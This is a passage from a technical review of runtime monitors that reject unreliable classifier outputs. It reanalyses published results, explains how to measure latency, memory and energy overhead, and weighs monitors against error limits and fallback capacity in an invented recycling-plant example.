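| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 0.414 |

The calculated values in the last column should be the same in every row. There are three different values, so the researchers probably did not test all the monitors on the same images. The random monitor's figures are also odd, because they imply that it rejected 51% of the images the classifier got wrong but only 39% of those it got right. That gap is too large to arise by chance with about 2,285 images.

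The decision tree and the fuzzy monitor have the same total, so at least those two may be comparable. The fuzzy monitor had the higher rejection precision, 55% against the decision tree's 48%, and both were above the detector's error rate of 41%. But the fuzzy monitor rejected only about 73 images, or 3.2%. It caught roughly one error in 24, and accepted accuracy rose from 0.586 to 0.590. Decision accuracy rose by 0.003, well within the range of chance.

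The researchers then counted only dangerous errors, in which the detector missed a stopped car ahead. There were about 11 of these, and the fuzzy monitor caught none. The researchers conclude that the monitor can improve safety without reducing availability, but a safety gain of zero doesn't support the claim about safety. They attribute the low gain to having already excluded the worst conditions. That is plausible for the dangerous errors, which affected only 0.5% of the images, but the detector still missed at least one object in 41% of the images. The test also included too few dangerous errors to show that the monitor is useless. A monitor that catches about 24% of such errors would still miss all 11 one time in 20.

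The difference between the two studies probably comes from what each monitor could observe. Weather and brightness describe a whole scene, and the detector can be right about one image and wrong about another in the same conditions. A second classifier receives the same input as the first, so a disagreement between them is evidence about the first classifier's answer for that input.

### The results on common measures

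The next table shows results recalculated from the published figures where possible. It includes rejection quality (recall divided by the false alarm rate), which is 1 for random rejection and helps separate the monitor's skill from the difficulty of the test.

| Test and monitor | Baseline | Delivered | Accepted | Decision | Rejection quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runways, ordinary: box | 0.798 | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.772 | 2.4 |
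| Runways, ordinary: all three | 0.798 | 0.487 | 0.823 | 0.584 | 1.2 |
| Runways, medium noise: box | 0.400 | 0.254 | 0.311 | 0.291 | 0.2 |
| Runways, strongly brightened: input | 0.395 | 0 | None accepted | 0.605 | 1.0 |
| Network traffic: SPROUT with logistic regression | 0.774 | 0.774 | 1.000 | 1.000 | In the thousands |
| Driving: fuzzy rules | 0.586 | 0.571 | 0.590 | 0.589 | 1.7 |
| Driving: decision tree | 0.586 | 0.379 | 0.632 | 0.573 | 1.3 |

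Only SPROUT on network traffic raised decision accuracy by doing much to separate wrong answers from correct ones. The input monitor raised accuracy more than the fuzzy rules did, but only because the model was wrong on most of the brightened images. With a rejection quality of 1, it did no better than rejecting everything.

The classifier's error rate partly explains why studies disagree. On ordinary landing images, the box monitor rejected 19.8% of the wrong answers and 8.3% of the correct ones. If it kept those rates, it would raise decision accuracy for any model that is wrong more than about 29% of the time and lower it for more accurate models. Monitors will therefore tend to help in studies where the classifier is often wrong, and to do harm in studies that use ordinary images and an accurate classifier.

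But the rates themselves also vary, as the box monitor shows. Three of the studies tested a version of it:

| Study | Model | Test | Matthews coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues, 2021 benchmark | LeNet | CIFAR-10 with road signs as new classes | 0.11 |
| Ferreira and colleagues, SENA | ResNet | CIFAR-10 with road signs as new classes | 0.66 |
| Dario and colleagues | Runway detector | Ordinary landing images | 0.15 |
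| Dario and colleagues | Runway detector | Medium noise | −0.38 |

The last two coefficients are calculated from SG, RH and AC. The first two rows use the same pair of image collections, yet the coefficient is six times as high in the second. One difference is that the 2021 figure measures OOD detection, while the SENA figure measures error detection.

Scoring alone can't explain the gap. In the 2021 test, the box monitor reportedly rejected 72% of the ordinary images, but LeNet was wrong on only about 23% of them. The monitor therefore rejected at least about 49% of the ordinary images even though LeNet had classified them correctly. Most of the improvement must come from the network, the monitor's settings or the mix of images. The two studies differed in all three, so we can't tell from their results how much each contributed. Running the 2021 monitors on the ResNet, with the settings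 unchanged, would be a simple way to find out.

Thresholds matter too, and one that rejects few training images may reject a larger share of later images. Dario and colleagues' input monitor checks four image properties, and they give 1% as an example of a cut-off. If the monitor excluded the most extreme 1% at both ends of each property, it could reject at most 8% of the training images. It rejected 19% of the ordinary test images, which show different runways. Grass, sand or snow around a new runway can change an image's brightness or colour without making the runway harder to find, so developers would need to check the rejection rate on new locations before relying on such a monitor.

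## Measuring processing time and memory

Accuracy figures don't show how long each answer took. A monitor uses extra processing time, memory and energy, together called its overhead. To measure it, the evaluator runs the same application with the monitor switched on and switched off:

*relative overhead = (time with the monitor − time without it) / time without it*

*From Sensors to Silicon* (2026), which describes a design for devices that detect and repair their own faults, uses this comparison for response time, energy and processor load. Timing the monitor by itself would leave out the time spent passing data to it and any slowdown it causes in the classifier.

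### How to take the measurements

The evaluator should measure processing time and memory on the hardware that the finished product will use. Small embedded boards have less computing power, memory and electrical power than a desktop computer, so times measured on a desktop are a poor guide to times on a board. The classifier must also run in the same software library with and without the monitor.

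If the system receives one image at a time, the test should also use one image at a time. Many researchers measure processing time on large batches, which keep a graphics processor busy and lower the average time per image. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), which introduces an OOD detector called DART, used batches of 200. Batches of that size are fine for comparing methods, but a camera that takes 30 images a second would need almost seven seconds to fill one.

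The first few runs are usually slow because the software is still loading the model and reserving memory, so the evaluator discards them. On a graphics processor, the program must also wait for the processor to finish before it stops the clock. A correction to the device's clock during the test would distort the times. *Disentangled and Distilled Encoder for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning with Rademacher Guarantees* (2025) describes a test of 1,000 images, one after another, on a Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots. The researchers turned off the network service that corrects the device's clock to avoid this problem.

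The evaluator then reports the median time, a high percentile and the longest time. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for computers in cars, uses the 99.9th percentile, the time within which 99.9% of inputs finish. At 30 images a second, the other 0.1% is one slow image about every 33 seconds. A test of 1,000 images would include only about one slow image, so a reliable figure needs many thousands of images. Shojaei and colleagues chose this percentile partly because a stricter one would have made the benchmark take weeks instead of about a day. Some inputs may take longer than any in the test, so a system with a hard deadline needs some margin.

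The choice of images also affects processing times. Object detectors, for example, propose more boxes in a busy scene and take longer to sort through them. The benchmark can send images at a fixed rate or send each one as soon as the system finishes the last. The fixed rate is closer to how a camera works, but only one of the first nine submissions used it.

A report on memory use needs to give both stored size and peak memory. Stored size is the disk space the classifier and monitor take up, and peak memory is the most working memory the system uses at any moment, including temporary results. The Jetson Nano study added up the sizes of the numbers in each model, which is closer to stored size. *Hyperspectral Calibration Detection* (2026) instead gives the peak memory of a program that finds changes between images. On one dataset, the program used at most about 270 MB, or 3.34% of the 8 GB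 on a newer board, the Jetson Orin Nano.

Energy matters when the system runs on a battery or could overheat. *Real-Time Sensing of Inaccessible Physical Fields* (2026) recorded the power use of a whole Jetson board during a test and added it up to find the energy per input. The paper cautions that the result isn't directly comparable with its data-centre figures, which cover only the graphics processor. To find a monitor's share of the energy, an evaluator can run the system with and without the monitor, for the same length of time and at the same image rate, and subtract one total from the other. The image rate matters because the board also uses power while idle.

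### Before, beside or after the classifier

The delay depends on where the monitor runs. Let *C* be the classifier's time, *M* the monitor's and *F* the fallback's.

| Monitor's position | Time for an accepted answer | Time for a rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the classifier | M + C | M + F |
| Beside the classifier | The longer of M and C | M + F |
| After the classifier | C + M | C + M + F |

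The first two positions mainly suit monitors that need only the input. The second row applies when the monitor has its own processor and the fallback can start without waiting for the classifier. *COMBOOD* (2026) applies the same rule to a detector with two parallel parts, timing each part and recording the longer time. If the parts share a processor, they slow each other down, and the real time may be closer to the sum of the two times.

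In an invented example, the classifier takes 10 milliseconds (ms) per image, the monitor takes 5 ms and the fallback takes 40 ms. The monitor rejects 15% of the images. The camera captures 30 images a second, so the system has about 33 ms to process each one.

| Monitor's position | Accepted | Rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 15 ms | 45 ms | 19.5 ms |
| Beside | 10 ms | 45 ms | 15.3 ms |
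| After | 15 ms | 55 ms | 21.0 ms |

All three averages are well within the 33 ms deadline, yet the system misses it on every rejected image. The median doesn't show this either, because most images are accepted, but a 99th percentile would. The misses may also cluster. In thick fog, the monitor might reject nearly every image, making nearly every answer late.

High percentiles of processing time can't be added like averages, because the monitor and the classifier may be slow on different images. The evaluator should therefore time the whole system on each image. Adding the longest possible time of each component gives an upper limit, though it may be higher than the longest time the system actually takes.

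Throughput, the number of images processed per second, can also hide delays. With two processors, the monitor can check one image while the classifier works on the next. The system then handles more images per second, but each answer still takes *C* + *M*. *Runtime Observability for Heterogeneous Attention Memory* (2026) reports results for a language model with a monitoring probe. When the probe checked one call in 16, throughput fell by about 20%, but the 99th-percentile wait for the first piece of output rose by 141%.

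### Three monitors on a laptop

Ferreira and colleagues measured time and memory in their 2021 benchmark, in which all three monitors appeared to make the classifier less accurate on ordinary images. They used a laptop processor and averaged the time per image. The total times include some other small tasks, and the memory figures are for images of German road signs.

| Monitor | Classifier's time | Monitor's time | Total time | Classifier's size | Monitor's size |
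|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 7.0 ms | 221.7 ms | 228.8 ms | 3.8 MB | 98.9 MB |
| Box | 2.1 ms | 52.9 ms | 55.1 ms | 4.3 MB | 6.4 MB |
| ODIN | 0.7 ms | 24.6 ms | 25.4 ms | 2.0 MB | 1.5 MB |

Monitoring took 96–97% of the total time in every case. Processing 30 images a second leaves about 33 ms for each image. Only the system with ODIN met that limit on average, and some of its images may have taken longer. The system with the box monitor could process about 18 images a second, and the one with the reconstruction monitor about four.

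The percentages are high mainly because the classifier, LeNet, is tiny. If a larger classifier took 20 ms and the box monitor still took 53 ms, the monitor's share of the total time would fall to 73%, but it would add the same delay. A relative overhead is therefore hard to interpret without the times in milliseconds.

The three systems also used different software libraries, which Ferreira and colleagues warn can cause slight differences in the classifier's time. But in the table, LeNet took ten times as long in the slowest system as in the fastest. If the library caused most of that difference, it could have had a similar effect on the monitors, so the table doesn't reliably show which monitoring method is fastest.

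LeNet's adjustable values, about 100,000 of them, need only 0.4 MB at the usual four bytes each. The reported file sizes are 5 to 11 times larger, so the saved files probably contain other data. These sizes don't measure how much working memory the systems needed.

The times in Ferreira and colleagues' text don't match those in their table. They write that all three monitors needed at most 0.07 seconds, except the box monitor when it used Isomap, a method for compressing the network's internal values. But the table lists 0.22 seconds for the reconstruction monitor. It also lists 0.053 seconds for the box monitor, which suggests that they timed it without Isomap, even though their best accuracy results for that monitor came from versions with Isomap. The published time and accuracy may therefore belong to different versions, in which case the more accurate version would be slower than the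 time listed.

### What makes a monitor slow or large

Monitors use the least time and memory when they reuse numbers that the classifier has already calculated. They use more when they run the network again, search through stored examples or add new models. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* compares several OOD detectors on ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The table gives each detector's extra arithmetic as a share of one forward pass (a single run of the network on an input).

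| Monitor | Extra arithmetic | Extra stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | Less than 0.0001% | None |
| DART | 0.02% | 0.04 MB |
| Nearest neighbours | 64% | 10,495 MB |
| Distance to class averages (MDS++) | 113% | 25 MB |
| ODIN | 300% | 8 bytes |

ODIN takes a lot of computation because it changes the image slightly and runs the network on it again. It chooses the change using a backward pass, which calculates how each pixel affects the output and takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass. ODIN stores almost nothing, but the backward pass keeps results from the network's layers in working memory, so ODIN's stored size is a poor indicator of its peak memory.

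ODIN's processing time grows with the classifier's. If ODIN needs three times as much arithmetic as the network, it would add roughly 60 ms to a classifier that takes 20 ms. ODIN was the fastest monitor in the laptop test, but it would then far exceed the 33 ms deadline. On LeNet, ODIN took about 35 times as long as the classifier instead of three times, probably because fixed software overhead outweighs the arithmetic in such a small network.

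A nearest-neighbour monitor compares each new image with stored training images. Here it stores 2,048 four-byte numbers for each of about 1.28 million images. This takes 10.5 GB, more than the total memory of an 8 GB Jetson Orin Nano. Two-byte numbers would halve that but leave less than 3 GB for everything else.

The same kind of monitor can add a large or small percentage to processing time, depending on the classifier. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) reports that processing with a nearest-neighbour search took 21–26% longer than with a very simple score in two tests, and 4–6% longer in the other two. The researchers found that the overhead was significant mainly with small, fast networks. Searching only among images of the predicted class should need fewer comparisons, but it took slightly longer in all four tests, so counting arithmetic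 operations can't replace measuring time.

MDS++ instead compares an image's internal values with the average values for each class, allowing for how much those values normally vary. The 113% is surprisingly high for this type of method. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) describes the extra time of a similar monitor as negligible. The difference may come from how the monitors were programmed. The 25 MB that MDS++ stores is exactly enough for 1,000 class averages and one table of variation shared by all classes. With a shared table, the monitor can adjust the image's values once instead of once per class, which would reduce the extra arithmetic to less than 1% of a forward pass (own calculation). An evaluator should therefore check whether a slow monitor is slow by design or inefficiently programmed.

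Some monitors need a separate model for every class. The reconstruction monitor takes up 2.3 MB per class, or 98.9 MB for the 43 classes of German road signs. With 1,000 classes it would need 2.3 GB. The box monitor also keeps separate data for each class, but it stores only the edges of its boxes, so it uses little memory.

Ensembles run several networks and compare their answers, so five networks of equal size need about five times the arithmetic of one. *QUTE* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2024) aims to reduce this overhead for microcontrollers with only kilobytes of memory. It adds several small output blocks to the end of a single network and uses them as the ensemble. Its models were 59% smaller than the closest earlier design, and on a microcontroller the method reduced delay by 31% on average. Both figures are relative to other monitors, so they don't measure how much time the method would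 add to a classifier that had no monitor.

A monitor can also have its own circuit. The one in *TERMon* (2026) checks whether eight values from a network stay within the ranges seen in normal operation, much like a small box monitor. It needs no dedicated memory blocks and takes two clock cycles, or 20 nanoseconds at an assumed clock speed of 100 MHz. It detected 88% of harmful faults in the network's stored weights on average. But with a threshold strict enough to keep false alarms rare, it missed most OOD inputs and successful attacks. Such a monitor uses almost no processing time or memory, but it is useful mainly against hardware faults.

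### How a late answer becomes a wrong one

Most accuracy tests compare an answer with the image that the system processed, however long the processing took. On a moving vehicle, the scene has changed by the time the answer arrives. A car at 50 km/h travels about 0.35 metres in the 25 ms that the system with ODIN took on the laptop, and 3.2 metres in the 229 ms that the slowest system took.

Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, developed a test that accounts for processing delay. They play a video at normal speed and, at every frame, compare the system's most recent answer with what the scene shows at that moment, even if that answer came from an earlier frame. They tested object detectors on city driving videos with 30 frames a second and scored them by average precision, which ranges from 0 to 100 and depends on finding objects and placing boxes around them accurately.

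| Detector | Time per frame | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate, without counting the delay | 700 ms | 38.0 |
| Accurate | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Medium | 78 ms | 10.6 |
| Medium, with faster image preparation | 57 ms | 12.0 |

The accurate detector lost more than four-fifths of its score when the score accounted for delay. The last two rows come closest to showing what a monitor's delay could do. They use the same detector at the same image size, but in the last row the researchers resized and adjusted the images on the graphics processor, which saved 21 ms. The slower version scored 12% lower. A monitor that added 21 ms to the faster version would probably reduce its score by a similar amount, even if it never rejected a correct answer.

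The fast detector finished before the next frame arrived, but the medium version, which did not, scored twice as high. Li and colleagues therefore consider it too strict to require every system to finish within one frame. A monitor that misses the 33 ms deadline can still be acceptable unless another part of the system depends on that deadline.

They also found that waiting for a new frame before starting can make the system's answers more current. If processing takes 55 ms, as with the box monitor on the laptop, the newest frame is 22 ms old when the system finishes the previous one. If the system starts on it at once, its answer will be 77 ms out of date when it arrives. If it waits 11 ms for the next frame, the answer will be only 55 ms out of date. A scheduling rule based on this raised the score from 12.0 to 13.0. Predicting how objects would move during the delay raised it to 16.7,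 and a slower but more accurate detector then raised it to 17.8.

Simulating an unlimited number of processors raised the best score only to 20.3. *Chanakya* (2021) reports a similarly modest gain and notes that extra processors let a system handle more frames but don't finish any single frame sooner.

Classifiers should suffer less than object detectors, because the class of an object usually stays the same as it moves across the image. The answer becomes wrong when a new object replaces the old one. If the system handles each frame as soon as it arrives, then roughly

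*share of time with an outdated answer = delay / time each object stays in view*

If each road sign is in view for two seconds, a delay of 25 ms makes the answer outdated about 1% of the time, and a delay of 229 ms about 11% of the time. Skipped frames would increase these percentages.

The delay also complicates the comparison with and without the monitor. One pass through the video is enough when only the answers matter, but not when timing matters too, because the classifier alone would have finished sooner and perhaps moved on to a newer frame. The evaluator can play the video twice, once with the monitor and once without, or use a simulation like that of Li and colleagues, which assigns each component a processing time and calculates when each answer would arrive. The assigned times should vary as the measured ones do, because an average would again hide the slow frames.

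In the streaming test, an old answer counts until a new one replaces it. If the system keeps its last accepted answer when the monitor rejects a new one, that answer becomes more outdated with each consecutive rejection. The test should therefore keep or clear the old answer after a rejection, as the real system would.

Later detectors have reduced the loss from delay, but some rely on finishing each frame before the next arrives. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) describes detectors that do this and predict what the next frame will show. Their streaming scores are close to their ordinary scores. *DaDe* (2022) notes that such a detector can predict only one frame ahead, so its performance can collapse when processing takes longer than one frame. If the detector takes 25 ms and a monitor that runs after it adds 10 ms, the total of 35 ms would exceed the 33 ms limit,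 and the prediction would be for a frame that had already passed.

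## Deciding whether the monitor is worth its overhead

A monitor is unusable if it finishes too late or rejects more inputs than the fallback can handle. The evaluator therefore checks the system's hard limits first, then the fallback's capacity, and compares overhead only among the designs that pass both checks.

In a hypothetical recycling plant, a camera photographs 30 objects a second on a conveyor belt, a classifier assigns each object to one of ten materials, and air jets push the object onto the matching belt. An object on the wrong belt can injure a worker or damage a machine. When the monitor rejects the classifier's answer, the object goes to a side belt, where people sort it by hand. The classifier and monitor have the same counts as in the 1,000-input example.

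### Limits come before costs

The plant sets four limits. An answer must arrive within 50 ms, before the object reaches the jets. The software must fit in 2 GB of memory. At most 6% of objects may end up on the wrong belt, and the classifier must handle at least 80% of objects without the side belt.

The evaluator compares each limit with a cautious figure: a high percentile for processing time, the peak for memory, and the unfavourable end of the confidence interval for the other two limits. The monitored classifier accepts wrong answers on 4% of objects, and the upper end of the confidence interval is 5.2%, so it meets the 6% limit. If the limit were 5%, the test would not have shown that the system meets it. The classifier alone is wrong on 10% of objects, so it fails the 6% limit however little computing it needs.

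Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses the same order. According to its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist*, a comparison of costs and benefits "cannot justify risks that are intolerable". The UK Ministry of Defence (2019) likewise rules out unacceptable risks in principle, unless they can be reduced or there are exceptional reasons to continue.

A system can meet a limit on average and still be dangerous in a particular condition. If dust on the lens raises the share of accepted errors to 9%, the system fails in dust, even if dust is rare enough to keep the average below 6%. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) proposes a demanding way to address this in training, in which developers would keep the risk below a set tolerance across a range of assumptions about how often each situation occurs.

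Sometimes no design meets a project's requirements. Suppose an aircraft project allowed accepted errors on at most 12% of images and required the system to accept at least 70% of images. None of the seven monitor combinations that Dario and colleagues tested would qualify. Only the combination of all three monitors kept accepted errors within the limit, at 10.5%, but it accepted just 59% of images. The project would need a better model or a better monitor, because no choice of weights could make any of these combinations acceptable.

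### Whether the fallback can take the load

At 30 objects a second, a rejection rate of 15% sends the fallback

*30 × 3,600 × 0.15 = 16,200 cases an hour*

If a person needs two seconds per object, nine people could just keep up, provided the objects arrived evenly and nobody took a break. Because the objects arrive in clumps, the plant employs twelve sorters, who can handle 21,600 objects an hour, equivalent to a rejection rate of 20%. Dario and colleagues' three monitors had a rejection rate of 41% on ordinary images, and at that rate the plant would need 25 people.

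The evaluator should therefore consider a fallback's peak load as well as its average load, because conditions that make the classifier unreliable can raise the rejection rate for minutes or hours. The evaluator also needs to know what happens once the side belt is full. The plant could slow the main belt, but a car can't slow the traffic around it. People may also make more mistakes when they hurry, so the evaluator should measure the fallback's accuracy when it is busiest.

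With video, the number of rejected frames can overstate the work that rejections create. If each road sign is in view for 60 frames and the monitor rejects all 60, 16,200 rejected frames come from only 270 signs.

### Adding overhead to the cost rule

The earlier cost rule left out overhead. If *K* is the monitor's overhead per input, in the same unit as the penalties, the rule becomes

*cost per input = E × RH + R × (SG + AC) + K*

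Suppose a rejection counts as a loss of 1 and an error as a loss of 10. The classifier alone has an expected loss of 10 × 0.10 = 1.00 per input. With the monitor, the expected loss is 10 × 0.04 + 0.15 = 0.55 before overhead, so the monitor is worth using if *K* is below 0.45. If an error counts as a loss of only 2, the expected loss is 0.20 without the monitor and 0.23 with it, so the monitor is not worth using even with no overhead.

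To estimate *K*, the plant needs to know what a rejection costs. A sorter who earns $18 an hour and takes two seconds per object costs $0.01 per rejection. Suppose the monitor needs a $1,500 computer that lasts five years. Running eight hours a day, the line sorts about 1.58 billion objects in that time, so the computer adds the cost of about 0.0001 rejections per object to *K*. HSE's checklist also includes installation, operation, training and maintenance. If engineers spend $60,000 a year retesting the monitor after changes to the classifier, *K* rises to about 0.02. The computer's price hardly matters in this example, but its speed and memory still determine whether the monitor meets the limits.

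In *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) use a similar rule for large language models (LLMs) but add a price for each second of waiting. This makes sense when a person is waiting for the answer. On the sorting line, an answer after 15 ms is worth as much as one after 40 ms, so a deadline describes the value of time better than a price per second.

They also show how to estimate the cost of an error from records. For medical diagnosis, they assume an average malpractice payout of $500,000 and estimate that about one diagnostic error in 1,500 leads to a claim, which gives $333 per error. This figure covers what the doctor or insurer pays, but not the harm to patients who never sue. HSE's checklist would include that harm, because it lists preventing injuries to workers and the public among the benefits of a safety measure.

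According to HSE, British law lets an employer omit a practicable safety measure only if its costs are grossly disproportionate to its benefits. HSE has no fixed formula, but its rules of thumb allow costs of up to twice the benefits for low risks to the public, three times for risks to workers and ten times for high risks to the public. When an error costs 2, the monitor prevents 2 × 0.06 = 0.12 of harm per object and costs 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17. The cost rule would reject it, but its costs are only about 1.4 times its benefits, so an employer would struggle to justify omitting it on grounds of cost.

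### Other uses of the same budget

Comparing the monitor only with the classifier alone can overstate its value. The same money or processing time could go toward a larger classifier or an ensemble, and a confidence threshold adds almost no overhead. The table adds the confidence threshold from the earlier example, which rejected 55 wrong answers and 95 correct ones, and a hypothetical larger classifier with 93% accuracy. All costs are per input and exclude overhead.

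| Design | Accepted errors | Cost if an error costs 10 | Cost if an error costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 10% | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Larger classifier | 7% | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Confidence threshold | 4.5% | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Monitor | 4% | 0.55 | 0.23 |

Excluding overhead, the larger classifier is cheaper than the monitor if one error costs less than five rejections would. But the plant can't use the larger classifier, because its 7% error rate is above the 6% limit.

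The threshold is the right baseline for judging the monitor. Compared with the classifier alone, the monitor is worthwhile if its overhead is no more than 0.45 per input, but compared with the threshold, that limit falls to 0.05. Suppose each method rejects 35 objects that the other accepts, and the classifier was wrong on 15 of those rejected only by the monitor and 10 of those rejected only by the threshold. The monitor's advantage is then 0.05 per object, with a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.14, so it may be due to chance.

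Experiments with real networks show that whether a monitor is worth its overhead depends heavily on the budget. *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation* (Xia and Bouganis, 2023) compares three systems that reject low-confidence answers: a single ResNet-50, an ensemble that averages the class scores of two ResNet-50s, and a cascade that runs the second network only on some images. The table gives their results on ImageNet.

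| System | Coverage at a 5% error rate | Error rate at 80% coverage | Multiply-add operations per image | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 54.2% | 12.9% | 4.09 billion | 39.7 ms |
| Ensemble of two | 57.5% | 11.7% | 8.18 billion | 84.2 ms |
| Cascade | 57.0% | 11.9% | 4.91 billion | 50.6 ms |

At 80% coverage, the ensemble's error rate among accepted answers is 1.2 percentage points lower than the single network's. It therefore accepts about one fewer wrong answer per 100 images (0.8 × 1.2), but it doubles the arithmetic. The cascade achieves most of that improvement with 20% more arithmetic than the single network.

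To compare methods at equal compute, Xia and Bouganis also enlarged single networks from two other families. A single larger network was slightly better than an ensemble that ran on every image when compute was low, but the ensemble could be better when compute was high. The cascades did better than single networks across the whole range, and one cascade matched a larger network's coverage at a 5% error rate with less than 30% of the arithmetic.

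*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) also finds a crossover, in a theoretical comparison of ensembles with single models trained using the same total compute. Under the paper's assumptions about how errors fall with model size and data, the ensemble does better only once the compute budget is large enough. This result is about training compute, whereas a monitor's overhead comes mostly from running it.

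More computing can also fail to improve results. *Ensembling Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested an ensemble of three runs of a model for tabular data, each with a different random seed. The ensemble took 75.7 seconds. When the researchers required 95% accuracy on accepted answers, it could accept only 62.1% of cases, while the best single model accepted 68.4%. They attribute this to the three runs being too alike. A more elaborate combination was slightly more accurate than the single model but took 178.5 seconds, 253 times as long. The single model must therefore have taken about 0.7 seconds, so the three-run ensemble probably used a slower base model, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ensembling.

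### Running a costly monitor only on doubtful inputs

Xia and Bouganis's cascade saves computing by using a second network only where it could change whether the system accepts an answer. They sent an image to the second network only if its confidence score fell within a window around the acceptance threshold that held about 10% of images on each side. The system accepts answers above this window and rejects those below it without a second check. The more common method sends every low-confidence answer to the second network, which uses much of the extra computing on answers that the system will reject anyway.

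The same idea works for a separate monitor. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 objects in the example have doubtful confidence scores. The table shows total savings before overhead.

| Objects | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Saving if an error costs 10 | Saving if an error costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 doubtful | 50 | 40 | 410 | 10 |
| 800 others | 10 | 50 | 40 | −40 |
| All 1,000 | 60 | 90 | 450 | −30 |

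If an error costs 10, checking the 800 other objects saves 0.05 per object, so it is worthwhile only if each check costs less than that. If an error costs 2, running the monitor on every object loses money, but running it only on the doubtful ones saves a little if each check costs less than 0.05.

Selective use helps most when each check uses resources, such as battery power or money for a remote server. It would save the recycling plant almost nothing, because engineers have to maintain the monitor however often it runs. It would also raise accepted errors from 4% to 5%, and the upper end of the interval, 6.4%, is above the plant's limit. The classifier made the ten extra errors with high confidence, and a selective monitor never checks high-confidence predictions.

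Selective use does not reduce peak memory if both components stay loaded, or the time for an input that needs both. In Xia and Bouganis's test, the cascade took 50.6 ms on average, but an image that went through both networks must have taken about 84 ms. A system with a 60 ms deadline could therefore use the single network but not the cascade. The average time can also rise. In some tests where half the images came from unfamiliar classes, more images fell inside the window, which slowed the cascade. Xia and Bouganis corrected this by resetting the window from the scores of incoming images, which requires no labels.

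A monitor can use criteria other than uncertainty to choose what to check. For example, Guerin and colleagues' drone monitor saves computing time by skipping ground where the drone wouldn't land.

The value of a cascade of language models depends heavily on how well the first model recognises doubtful answers. Zellinger and Thomson let a first model answer difficult mathematics questions and pass those it was unsure about to a stronger one. If waiting cost nothing, sending every question to the stronger model was generally better than using a cascade once an error cost more than $0.10. One cascade remained better for errors costing up to $10,000. Its first model, Llama 3.1 405B, was less accurate alone than a smaller alternative but better at identifying its own errors.

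Zellinger and Thomson measure this ability by how many more errors the first model passes on than random selection would. For the monitor in the example, this is 60 − 15 = 45 per 1,000 inputs. The exceptional result should be treated with some caution, because the test had only 250 questions and Llama 3.1 405B also graded the answers. They think using it as the grader had little effect, since it had the correct answers to compare with.

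*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tests a monitor that checks text for false statements using a cascade of models, calling another model only when the previous one is uncertain. The cascade needed 1.1 to 1.3 calls per item and took about a fifth as long as GPT-6-sol, a large general model. It did at least as well as GPT-6-sol on three of five types of error but was 3.9 and 7.1 percentage points worse on the other two. The best settings differed by error type, so developers would need to tune such a cascade for the errors they expect.

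### The argument over a single score

The main objection to combining errors, rejections, computing and delay into a single total is that a good result on one item can offset an unacceptable result on another. Suppose the plant assigned a penalty of 10 to each error and 0.1 to each millisecond. The classifier alone would take 10 ms and have a total penalty of 1.00 + 1.00 = 2.00, and the monitored classifier would take 15 ms and have a total of 0.55 + 1.50 = 2.05. The plant would choose the classifier alone because it is 5 ms faster, even though it puts 10% of objects on the wrong belt and both designs easily meet the deadline.

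The National Academies add that general performance measures are usually not enough to judge safety, and that engineers still poorly understand the trade-offs between a system's qualities. A formula with precise weights can hide that uncertainty.

Defenders of a single score reply that limits can rule out designs but can't rank the ones that remain. For example, the monitor and the threshold both meet all the plant's limits. The monitor accepts fewer errors and the threshold needs less upkeep, but the limits don't determine which advantage matters more. Zellinger and Thomson make this argument about charts that plot accuracy against cost. These charts show which designs are worse in every respect, but they can't rank a cheap, error-prone model against an expensive, accurate one.

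They also prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, every set of limits corresponds to a set of prices, just as a single target for errors or coverage implies a weight. In the example, with *K* at 0.02, the monitor becomes cheaper than the larger classifier when an error costs more than about 5.7 rejections, even if the larger classifier adds no overhead. A manager who insists on the 6% limit but prices an error at 2 rejections should explain why the two are inconsistent. The price may leave out injuries, or the limit may come from a regulation.

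Limits are still needed despite this correspondence, because error costs are uncertain and a limit protects people even if someone has set a cost too low. The sensible approach is to apply the limits first, then use weights only to compare the designs that pass. HSE also expects employers to vary their assumptions and check whether the conclusion changes, which here means repeating the calculation with several error costs.

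### A completed report

The report below is for the invented plant, which estimates that one error is as bad as 10 rejections. The time and memory figures are also invented.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Question | Should the sorting line use the monitor? |
| Test | 1,000 labelled objects from separate deliveries, in normal conditions; classifier frozen; all settings fixed on other data |
| Counts | 810 correct accepted, 40 wrong accepted, 90 correct rejected, 60 wrong rejected |
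| Accuracy | Baseline 90%, delivered 81%, accepted 95.3%, decision 87% |
| Time: at most 50 ms | 22 ms at the 99.9th percentile: passes |
| Memory: at most 2 GB | 1.1 GB at peak: passes |
| Accepted errors: at most 6% | Monitor 4% (interval up to 5.2%) and threshold 4.5% (up to 5.8%): both pass. Classifier alone 10% and larger classifier 7%: both fail |
| Coverage: at least 80% | 85% for monitor and threshold (interval down to 82.8%): both pass |
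| Fallback | 16,200 objects an hour; twelve sorters can handle 21,600. The main belt slows if rejections exceed 20% |
| Cost per object, with overhead | Monitor 0.57, threshold 0.60 |
| Difference | Monitor cheaper by 0.03; 95% interval from 0.06 dearer to 0.12 cheaper |
| If the cost of an error changes | Monitor cheaper above 4 rejections, threshold cheaper below |
| Not tested | Dusty lens, wet objects, night shift |
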